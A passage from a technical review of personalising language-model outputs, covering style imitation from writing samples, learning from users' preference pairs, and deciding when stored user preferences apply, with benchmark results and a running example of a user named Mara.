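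In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) found that relevant samples worked better than random ones. They had three newer models write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Four samples retrieved for similarity to the task gave higher word overlap than four random samples by the same person in all 27 comparisons. For abstracts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, ROUGE-1 was 0.419 with relevant samples, 0.390 with random ones and 0.377 with none.

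The two results are compatible because word-overlap scores depend on content as well as style. An old abstract about the same subject supplies technical terms that the new one is likely to need. An LLM judge also gave texts generated from relevant samples slightly higher marks for style, but it compared each text with the user's real one, so shared content may have influenced it too. For a service that drafts Mara's emails, relevant samples are probably the better choice if she wants a usable draft, but it is less clear that they help the draft sound like her.

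Better instructions also helped. The standard prompt in this test contains little more than an instruction to follow the patterns in the samples. Patel and colleagues instead asked the model to identify the author's habits silently, write a draft and check it against the samples before answering. With the same samples, this raised DeepSeek's ROUGE-L for abstracts from 0.234 to 0.273. A written style profile without the samples did worse than this prompt in all 27 comparisons.

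### Imitation by newer models

The 2025 study used models that are now out of date, and it had no large human evaluation. It also covered only English and always took the samples from the same genre as the new text.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the basic test with models from late 2025. It used the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent style from a pool of 2,144. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a product from a different category. An authorship model measured the distance between the new review and the samples. An imitation counted as successful if this distance was below the threshold that best separated pairs of real texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

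| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples, and 690 when the prompt told it not to copy. Different reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches. Sentences such as "And THAT is all that matters to me" fit almost any product, so Gemini could reuse them unchanged in a new review. An assistant that did this in Mara's emails would sound like her, but her colleagues might notice the repeated sentences.

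Five of the six models imitated authors more closely when the authors' samples were more consistent. For DeepSeek, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. All 100 reviewers were more consistent than most people, so most people would probably be harder to imitate than these results suggest.

A text that fails these tests may still satisfy the user. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for tasks such as wedding vows and apologies, and wrote other texts unaided. The model wrote the drafts from the participants' notes, without samples of their writing. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style, but by an automatic measure they remained closer to the model's. The participants still considered the edited drafts to be as representative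 of their style as the texts they had written alone. Having edited the drafts themselves may have contributed to this, so users might judge a model's unedited imitation less favourably.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing to a prompted model's imitations of acclaimed authors, but they preferred the model's writing once it was fine-tuned. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same reversal after fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Models can therefore write much less machine-like prose than these prompts elicited, although an author's complete works show far more of their style than a handful of emails would.

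### Trial-Error-Explain

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, tried to get more out of a few samples without changing the weights. Their method, TICL, adds the model's own failed imitations to the prompt. It starts with seven writing tasks and the texts that the user wrote for them:

1. TICL sets one task aside and puts examples from the others into a prompt. The model uses this prompt to write its own text for the task.
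2. The model compares its attempt with the user's real text. It explains how the style differs and decides whether the two are consistent.
3. If they aren't, TICL stores the attempt and the explanation alongside the user's text. Later prompts that use this example include all three.
4. TICL repeats this for every task and goes through the whole set four times. It keeps the version of the prompt that works best on two further texts by the user.

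If the model's attempt at one of Mara's invitations begins "I hope this finds you well", the explanation might say that Mara skips pleasantries and starts with the event. The final prompt would contain her invitation, the failed attempt and the explanation. PROSE also learns from comparing the model's attempts with the user's writing, but it turns the comparisons into a description of the user, whereas TICL keeps the mistakes as examples of what to avoid. Once the prompt is ready, each new text takes only one call to the model.

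Cho and colleagues tested TICL on ten students' emails and essays and ten journalists' articles. GPT-4o was given five of an author's texts and chose which of two new texts was closer in style. The table shows how often it chose the model's text over the author's own. A rate of 50% would mean it had no preference.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
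|---|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | 2.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Samples only | 21.0% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL | 31.0% | 28.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the samples, and TICL added between 2.5 and 11 points. TICL made GPT-4o use fewer formal connecting words, such as "additionally", and more casual phrases, such as "so why". TICL with Claude won 79.5% of comparisons for students and 91.5% for journalists against DITTO, a method that trains a small model for each author. But Claude with only the samples won 74.0% and 86.5%, so much of TICL's advantage over DITTO came from using a stronger model.

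The explanations were the most useful addition. Without them, Claude's score for students fell from 54.5% to 46.0%, which removed 77% of TICL's gain over samples alone. Claude and GPT-4o could each use explanations written by the other with little effect on the results, but a complete prompt developed with one model worked badly with the other. GPT-4o scored 18.3% with Claude's prompt, less than with samples alone. A service that switched models might therefore have to rebuild every user's prompt. Smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, did poorly because they imitated the bad examples.

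The evaluation probably favours TICL. The judge assessed eight aspects of style, such as length, punctuation and choice of words, and TICL's prompts listed the same eight. An LLM judge also selected the best version of each prompt. Cho and colleagues chose the 20 authors whose real texts the judge could identify most reliably, at about 97% accuracy, so these authors probably have a more consistent style than most people. Each author had only three test tasks, and no people rated TICL's texts. Three annotators identified the students' real texts with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the judge.

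## Showing the model which answers a user preferred

Writing samples show how a user writes, whereas preference pairs show how the user judges what a model has written. Each pair contains an answer that the user rejected as well as the one they chose. A system can put several pairs from one user into the prompt, followed by a new request x. The model then either predicts which of two new answers, A and B, the user would prefer, or writes an answer of its own:

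choice = M(join(pair₁, …, pairₙ, x, A, B))

y = M(join(pair₁, …, pairₙ, x))

Most studies test prediction because it is easy to score against the user's real choice. Prediction is also directly useful, because a reward model that could predict Mara's choices could rank several draft menus so that she sees only the best one.

### What a few choices can reveal

Researchers usually describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, the general form of the earlier formula for Mara's recipes. It gives each answer a utility u, a number for how much the user values that answer. The probability that the user prefers answer a to answer b is the logistic function of the difference:

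P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If two answers have equal utility, the user has a 50% chance of picking either one. The chance of picking the answer with higher utility is 73% when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices, so a user for whom the short answer has 1 more unit of utility still picks the long one 27% of the time.

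Suppose there are two equally common types of user. One gains 1 unit from the short answer and the other loses 1. Before Mara has made any choices, the chance that she will prefer a short answer is 50%. She then chooses the short answer three times in a row. A user of the first type would do this with probability 0.73³, or about 0.39, and a user of the second type with probability 0.27³, or about 0.02. The probability that Mara belongs to the first type is therefore

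0.39 / (0.39 + 0.02) = 0.95

and the probability that she will prefer the next short answer is

0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.71

If we reverse the labels, the prompt contains the same six answers, but Mara has rejected the short one each time. The probability that she belongs to the first type falls to 0.05, and the probability that she will prefer the next short answer falls to 0.29. Only the labels have changed, so a model that learns from her choices should now predict that she will reject the next short answer.

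### Reversing the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on reward models. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, to score answers when the prompt contained four of a user's preference pairs. All the users were simulated. In two of the three datasets, each user always preferred the answer with the higher rating on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

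The third dataset came from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, an early attempt to simulate a large and varied group of users. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each, and ten existing reward models score every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer y to a request x is

R(x, y) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

These users disagree more than users simulated with written personas. When Zollo and colleagues asked a reward model to judge answers on behalf of 1,000 personas, a single answer won a majority for close to 90% of the prompts. With the weighted users, only about half of the prompts had such a majority. However, nobody can describe a weighted user in words or check whether a real person has those tastes, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their benchmark closely reproduces human behaviour.

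For the reversal test, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels in some or all of the four pairs. They kept only the cases where every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test question. A model that had learned from the labels should have changed its prediction each time, but on average 85.95% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

The pairs did have some effect on the models. On the dataset with two types of user, adding the pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training questions from 48.4% to 97.1%. But it scored only 53.3% on new questions, where guessing would give 50%.

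Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned a shortcut. The pairs contain earlier questions and answers as well as labels, and a model can recognise a training case from those texts. It might memorise, for example, that the case with the questions about lunch and eggs goes with the short menu. It would then choose correctly in training without using the labels, but fail on a new question. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment does not identify which parts of the text the models relied on.

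An instruction to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. With the instruction, the smaller model changed slightly more of its predictions on the first dataset (9.0% instead of 6.8%) but far fewer on the second (8.2% instead of 20.8%).

These models are tiny by current standards, so the test does not show that a large assistant would ignore the labels. Examples of a user's choices improved the predictions of the 70-billion-parameter model in SynthesizeMe, but without a reversal test, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels.

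### Writing the pairs into temporary weights

The remedy in *Using Context Is Not Enough* is a method named P-TTT, which uses the pairs to make a temporary change to some of the model's weights. Let k⁺ be the list of numbers that represents the chosen answer inside the model, and k⁻ the list for the rejected answer. Let v be a direction linked to high scores, which the model learned during training. For each pair, P-TTT updates a block of weights W:

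W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η sets the size of the change. A new answer with representation k then gains or loses score in proportion to the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k over all the pairs. In other words, its score rises if it resembles the answers that the user chose and falls if it resembles the rejected ones.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, one for meat-free and one for short. Mara's lunch pair differs only in the food, so k⁺ − k⁻ is (1, 0). Her egg pair differs only in length, so its difference is (0, 1). The two differences add up to (1, 1). A short vegetarian menu, with k = (1, 1), gains 2 units, and a long recipe for roast chicken, with k = (0, 0), gains nothing. Reversing the labels would make the menu lose 2 units.

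The labels determine the sign of the change, so the model cannot use the pairs without using the labels. In the reversal test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of the predictions. The rest may have stayed the same because the score also includes a contribution from the shared weights, which does not depend on the user.

The table shows how often the 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted the user's choice on new questions. MRM is a competing method that fine-tunes a few parameters for each user.

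| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Four pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt, because the model does not have to process them again for every answer it scores. But the developer must train the model to work with the temporary weights, so P-TTT cannot personalise a frozen model.

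### Picking an answer and writing one

Other small models have also had trouble predicting choices from examples. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users a fixed questionnaire. In one dataset, ten characters from a fantasy game each choose among three actions in a given situation. In the other, eight users each choose among four explanations, which vary in difficulty, detail and tone. GPT-4o wrote the options and made the choices.

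The prompt contained all of a user's training choices, 64 for the game and 50 for the explanations. In a second version, the model described the user before it made a prediction. The table compares these prompts with FaRM, a reward model that learns from the same choices.

| Method | Game, Llama 3.2 3B | Game, Phi-4-mini | Explanations, Llama 3.2 3B | Explanations, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
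| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Choices in the prompt | 40.9% | 45.5% | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| Choices in the prompt, user described first | 38.0% | 43.7% | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| FaRM | 63.9% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 75.3% |

The choices therefore contained much more information than the prompted models extracted. FaRM has GPT-4o name 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour, and a small language model scores each answer on every feature. It then learns only 20 weights per user with an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options. With options a₁ to a_K,

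P(user chooses aᵢ) = exp(u(aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(u(aⱼ))

where u is the weighted sum of the feature scores. The language model never has to work out the user's taste from a long list of examples, because the statistical model does that part.

The same kind of prompt was more useful when Llama had to write an answer. When the prompt included the user's choices, an LLM judge preferred Llama's text to an unpersonalised version in 73.6% of comparisons for the game and 66.3% for the explanations. These figures rose to 79.2% and 70.3% when the user was described first, close to the 80.5% and 73.8% for one version of FaST, which uses FaRM to fine-tune a model for each user.

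Thonet and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the format, since the model had to reply with an option's number and language models mostly learn to produce ordinary text. A model can also imitate the tone of the chosen answers without comparing the options. For either reason, a model that predicts Mara's choices badly may still write something closer to her taste.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, retrieved the three most relevant preference pairs for each request and gave them to Llama 2 7B. Its predictions were close to random guessing and worse than those of every other personalisation method in the comparison. The paper suggests the model was too small to pick up subtle preferences from examples.

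Dong and colleagues also explain why personal examples may add little, even for a capable model. If people mostly agree, a shared reward model already predicts their choices. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the majority's choice matched each of the five annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time. In a synthetic dataset with deliberately opposed preferences, it matched each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time. Prediction accuracy is also limited by how consistently a person chooses. If a shared model predicts 85% of Mara's choices and she would repeat only 90% of them, personalisation can add at most five percentage points.

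### Examples from the same person

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, tested larger models on judgements by real people. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. For each pair, the annotator chose one answer or marked "neutral". The prompt contained one to eight of an annotator's judgements, and the model had to predict 60 others by the same person.

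Some examples also included an interface log or a spoken explanation. The log recorded what the annotator had opened on the screen, in what order and for how long. Annotators gave their explanations while watching a replay of their own session. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and four example counts. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
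|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements, logs and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |

As a control, He and colleagues replaced the annotator's examples with other people's. On the judgements where this comparison was possible, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% for harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% for helpfulness. The models therefore learned something specific to the annotator, not just how the task works.

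Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations performed best overall. It predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness judgements, compared with 48.2% without examples, and 55.8% of the helpfulness judgements, compared with 50.0%. Going from four to eight examples made almost no difference on average.

A much simpler method, always predicting the label that a person used most often (such as "neutral"), gave results that did not differ significantly from those of PersonaJudge on either task. Personal information should matter most where an annotator disagreed with the majority, but the models predicted only 36% to 37% of those judgements correctly, slightly better than random guessing.

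People who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness. Many preference datasets leave out that option, so they may make users look more decisive than they are. If Mara has no preference between a bean wrap and a lentil salad, a system that makes her pick one will still record a preference.

### What a label leaves out

The explanations probably helped because they gave the reason for a choice, which a label doesn't do. A remark such as "I don't eat chicken" would explain why Mara picked the short bean recipe. But collecting explanations took the annotators roughly five times as long per item as collecting the interface logs, and few users would explain their choices to an assistant every day.

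A label also leaves out how strong the preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study this problem in a simplified language model with a single layer. It averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear rule to the result. If a choice of the short answer counts as +1 and a choice of the long one as −1, the average label for a user with a utility difference of g is

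tanh(g/2)

The average label is 0.46 for g = 1 and 0.91 for g = 3, so it only roughly doubles when the utility difference triples. A rule that multiplies the average by 2.16 correctly turns 0.46 into 1 but turns 0.91 into 1.96 instead of 3. The model would then predict that the second user picks the short answer 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. Adding more examples does not remove this error because the average is already exact.

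Sun and colleagues propose adding the time the user took to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They present the result as a basic limit on what a model can learn from choices alone, but the proof covers only this one-layer model. Ordinary logistic regression, which accounts for the curve, can recover the utilities from enough varied choices without timing data. Response time may still help when there are few choices.

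Adding interface logs, which included timing, lowered accuracy in PersonaJudge, so adding such data to a prompt may not help. He et al. suggest that a summary, such as the total time spent on an answer, might be more useful than a list of individual events.

### Training a model in advance to use the pairs

A developer can also train a language model to learn from preference pairs before any real user arrives. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, did this with Llama 3.2 3B. Each round of training has three steps:

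1. The system selects a simulated user and puts a few of that user's preference pairs in the prompt.
2. It adds a request from another pair by the same user, without showing which answer the user preferred.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The third step compares the model in training, π, with a copy of the starting model, π₀. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the training measures

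h = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². At first, h is zero. It rises as the model shifts towards the preferred answer, and the setting β determines how large the shift should become. After training, the weights are the same for everybody, and a new user only has to provide some preference pairs for the prompt.

This training could produce the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues suspected, so Singh and colleagues put much of their work into the data. They generated more than a million preferences from simulated users. To make the answers differ in substance, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints could include watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class.

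They also made each user's choices consistent. If a persona does not mention diet, a model could choose vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a persona was too vague to settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the persona, which then guided later choices.

Another version, FSPO with RAT, learns to write a description of the user from the pairs before it answers. The table shows how often an LLM judge chose each method's answers over the original Llama model's on general questions, for simulated users who were not in the training data.

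| Method | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO) | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with RAT | 90.3% |
| True persona in the prompt, no extra training | 90.9% |

The last row shows that the original model could already follow a description of the user. It was worse at working out that description from the pairs, and RAT almost closed the gap. Preference training without FSPO's personal examples (second row) produced much of the improvement over the original model, perhaps because it made the answers more appealing to users in general.

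Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO on 50 people, using 11 questions. The participants first marked which answer they preferred in some pairs, and these marked pairs went into the prompt. They then compared FSPO's answers to new questions with another model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred FSPO to the original Llama in 68% of comparisons, and to a model fine-tuned on answers from the same dataset in 72%.

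This is better evidence than a simulation because the participants judged the answers by their own preferences. But neither of the other models had received the preference training without personal examples, so the study does not show how much of FSPO's advantage came from personalisation. Running FSPO with another participant's pairs would have been a useful control. The questions were also limited to harmless recommendations on subjects such as travel and hobbies.

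### Preferences that depend on the situation

So far, each user has had one set of preferences for every request, but real users may want different things in different situations. Mara might pick a ten-minute recipe before a night shift and a more ambitious one when her colleagues are coming over. A preference pair records which recipe she chose but may not record the occasion.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can connect a preference to the right situation. The benchmark has 756 simulated histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. It uses feedback in conversation instead of preference pairs. In one history, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr Chen, but on computational methods when working with Dr Park. The researcher never states this as a rule and only objects to drafts until the assistant gets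 them right. The new request then mentions one of the two colleagues, and the model has to infer what the researcher wants.

To score the result, GPT-4o splits the true preference and the model's description of it into separate requirements. Precision is the share of the model's requirements that are correct, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the model found, with half credit for partial matches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall of the ten models, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

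When the models received only the conversations with the relevant preference, their combined scores rose by about 20 to 30 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% precision and 84.5% recall. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst results each from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had used a preference from the wrong situation in 86% of its results, and Llama had done so in 40%. In another 50%, Llama stated only what was obvious from the request.

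Most models did worst on histories in which the user had the opposite preference in a different situation. They usually did best when the user's preference for the same situation had changed over time, because they favoured recent conversations, which contained the new preference. In HorizonBench, by contrast, users never stated the new preference.

The models had less trouble writing a suitable answer. When the prompt stated the correct preference, seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 for following it. A system that stores Mara's choices could therefore help the model by noting the situation for each one, such as "quick meal before work" or "dinner for guests".

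### Using choices to select a prompt

A system can also learn from a user's choices without showing them to the language model. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses these choices to select from six fixed prompts. Each prompt gives the model a different role as a tutor. One tutor writes rigorous proofs, for example, while another works through examples and another asks guiding questions. For every question, the system, CODuel, selects two roles, shows the student an answer from each and records which answer the student prefers.

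CODuel assumes that the utility of role p for question q is

u(p, q) = aₚ + b·g(p, q)

where aₚ is how much the student likes that role in general, g is another model's estimate of how well the role suits the question, and b is how much this suitability matters to the student. A student may generally like worked examples but prefer a proof for a particular definition. CODuel estimates aₚ and b with the Bradley–Terry formula and updates them after every choice, so the labels directly affect what it learns.

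CODuel also uses earlier students' choices to make a first guess about what a new student will prefer. If many students who liked guiding questions disliked summaries, a new student who chooses a guiding question may dislike summaries too. Earlier choices can be misleading when students have little in common, so CODuel uses them only while they make its predictions better than learning from each student alone.

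Each question has a cost, called regret, because the student may see two answers that are not the best available:

regret = 2u(best) − u(first shown) − u(second shown)

If the best role is worth 1.0 to the student and the system shows roles worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must show two different roles. If the second-best role is worth 0.9, the minimum is 0.1 and the excess is 0.4. The table shows how much of the excess regret from random selection each method removed, for three groups of 350 simulated students who each asked 24 questions.

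| Method | New profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two roles for everybody | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| CODuel without earlier students' choices | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best two roles for each student, known in advance | 76% | 66% | 68% |

Learning from other students was the most important part of the method, and it helped more as more students used the system. Using earlier students' choices reduced CODuel's excess regret by 14% to 16% in the first quarter of each run and by 27% to 31% in the last quarter.

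A language model, GPT-6-luna, simulated the students. Two of the researchers read 204 of the comparisons and judged which answer the student in the profile would prefer. GPT-6-luna's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The model was about as reliable as another person reading the same profile, but nobody has tested CODuel with real students. Puech and colleagues also note that the style students prefer may not be the one that helps them learn most. If a student always picked the finished solution over the guiding question, CODuel would learn to stop asking questions.

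## Judging when a stored preference applies

Mara's stored records include the fact that she doesn't eat meat or fish, and a good search would find this when she asks for ideas for Friday's dinner with colleagues. The record is true and on the right subject, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should suggest, because her colleagues may eat meat. If Mara is making one dish for everyone, it should be vegetarian so that she can eat it. If she is ordering from a restaurant, one vegetarian dish among several may be enough. If she has already eaten and only wants to feed her guests, her own diet hardly matters.

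Over-personalisation means using personal information where it does not improve the answer or makes it worse. Under-personalisation means leaving out personal information that the answer needs. Updating a record corrects it when a preference has changed, but would not prevent either error here, because Mara's record is correct in all three cases.

### Ignore, support or dominate

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, introduced RPEval, a benchmark that pairs everyday requests with user preferences. Each preference has one correct treatment:

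- Ignore: the preference has no bearing on the request. Liking the colour blue shouldn't affect a reading list.
- Support: the preference can improve the answer, but general suggestions are welcome too. Someone who likes spicy food may appreciate a few spicy options in a list of restaurants.
- Dominate: the answer has to follow the preference. A vegetarian who is ordering food should not get a recommendation for steak.

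Confusing these treatments leads to three kinds of error.

| What the model does | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the preference | Correct | Under-personalisation | Under-personalisation |
| Uses it as support | Redundant information | Correct | Redundant information |
| Lets it dominate | Filter bubble | Filter bubble | Correct |

In a filter bubble, the answer contains only suggestions that fit the preference, although others would also suit the user. One parent who liked high-protein food asked for vegetable dishes because their child had started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, a beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp. An answer contains redundant information when it mixes personal and general suggestions but the user wanted only one kind. A user who liked elegant tableware asked what to pack for a camping trip with a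 dog, and GPT-4.1's list included a mini vase for flowers.

Some errors produce unsuitable advice, not just unnecessary text. Another user, who enjoyed challenging routes, asked for a family-friendly drive with a child. GPT-4.1 proposed an unpaved gravel road, a hike on a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the benchmark's requests and preferences, and human annotators checked the 953 cases in the test set. In one test, people and models had to identify the correct way to treat a single preference. The models had instructions to decide whether and how to use the preference.

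| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The human scores may be slightly too high, because the team discarded the 3.8% of cases in which an annotator still disagreed with the label. Those cases are far too few to explain the gap between people and models on irrelevant preferences. When there were several preferences at once, people treated all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while the models did so in 2% to 6%.

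Searching for relevant records would not solve this problem. When Feng and colleagues chose how to treat each preference by its similarity to the request, they got 36% of cases right, hardly better than guessing among three options.

They also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence is mixed. In the table, Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst at this. The pattern appears only in the test where models wrote full answers. With the same kind of reminder, Qwen ignored irrelevant preferences in 38% of cases there, and the three larger models did so in 2% to 8%.

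### Inferring the intent from the wording

The way a user words a request gives some evidence of what they want. If Mara wanted a strictly vegetarian menu, she might have asked for "vegetarian dinner ideas". If she were asking only for herself, she would have had no reason to mention her colleagues. Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a method named RP-Reasoner. Let i be a possible intent, x the request and m the stored preferences. By Bayes' rule,

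P(i | x, m) ∝ P(x | i, m) · P(i | m)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a user with this intent would phrase the request this way. The second is the probability, before we see the request, that someone with these preferences has this intent. Here are some invented figures for Mara's dinner.

| Intent | Likely before the request | Chance of this wording | Product | Likely after the request |
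|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore her diet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Some vegetarian dishes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Only vegetarian dishes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 27% |

Before the request, a fully vegetarian menu was the most likely intent. The wording shifts the balance towards a mixed one.

RP-Reasoner uses rankings because Feng and colleagues did not expect a language model to estimate the probability of a phrase directly. The model ranks the possible intents by how closely the request matches what a user with each intent would ideally have written, and again by how plausible each intent is for this user. The method picks the intent with the lowest sum of ranks and breaks ties at random. In Mara's case, the mixed menu ranks first for wording and second for plausibility, for a total of 3. The vegetarian menu gets 3 + 1 = 4, and ignoring her diet gets 2 + 3 = 5.

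Rankings discard the size of the differences. Suppose the preference were a severe allergy, with a 99% prior probability that it should dominate. Bayes' rule would still favour that intent after the same request, but the ranks, and therefore the result, would not change. The implementation also departs from the formula because the prompt that ranks intents by plausibility includes the request.

RP-Reasoner still made the models considerably better at choosing how to treat a preference. Overall accuracy on single preferences rose from 51% with an ordinary prompt to 77% for GPT-4.1, and from 52% to 76% for GPT-5. On preferences the models should ignore, accuracy rose from 26% to 70% for GPT-4.1 and from 6% to 50% for GPT-5. Asking the models to reason step by step, without the two rankings, raised overall accuracy only to 61% for GPT-4.1 and 63% for GPT-5, but it took about half as much computation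 as RP-Reasoner.

The results were more uneven when models had to write answers with several preferences in the prompt. The paper reports that, compared with the best alternative, RP-Reasoner increased the share of answers that treated every preference correctly by 258%, increased accuracy on individual preferences by 35% and reduced the severity of errors by 26%. The first figure is large partly because the starting point was low. Most of the gain came from requests that needed no personal information, where the model should have ignored every preference. On these, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 0% to 63% and GPT-5's from 0% to 55%. When one to three of the preferences did apply, the models still rarely treated the whole list correctly. GPT-4.1 stayed at 1% and GPT-5 went from 1% to 4%.

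Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on failures collected from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. RP-Reasoner treated every preference correctly in 73.4% of these cases, but an ordinary prompt did so in 48.2%, so the method accounts for only part of that success.

### The same request in two situations

A model could score well on some of RPEval's cases by learning that certain preferences seldom matter for certain requests. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) rules out this strategy by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation. In one example, a user who wants food to be mouth-numbingly hot asks, "What should I order?" The preference should guide the answer when the user is choosing dinner at a noodle place and nobody else is sharing the bowl, but not when the person sharing the food has been hiccuping after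 trying the table sauce.

PairPref has 1,227 such pairs, built from 45 preferences. The change may be in who is present, who will receive something, how much time or money is available, or how someone feels. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and another model checked them. The model under test receives the preference in a list of 16 memories, then the situation, sometimes unrelated conversation, and finally the request. Its instructions are to use memories when relevant, without forcing them into the answer.

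In one version of the test, the model chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, two depart from it (with or without saying so) and one is off topic. The model succeeds on a pair of situations if it picks the reply that follows the preference where the preference applies, and either of the two that depart from it where it doesn't. Random choices would succeed on 12.5% of pairs.

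In the other version, the model writes its own answers. It succeeds only if it uses the preference in the situation where it applies, leaves it out in the other, and gives a suitable answer in both.

| Model | Chose properly in both situations | Wrote properly in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
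| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The first two columns of figures use different scoring rules, so the difference between them does not measure how much harder writing is than choosing. A better comparison uses the same pairs for both tasks. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations for 719 of the pairs that also had usable written answers. Its written answers used the preference both times for only 641 of those (89%), so a model can recognise a suitable reply and still fail to write one.

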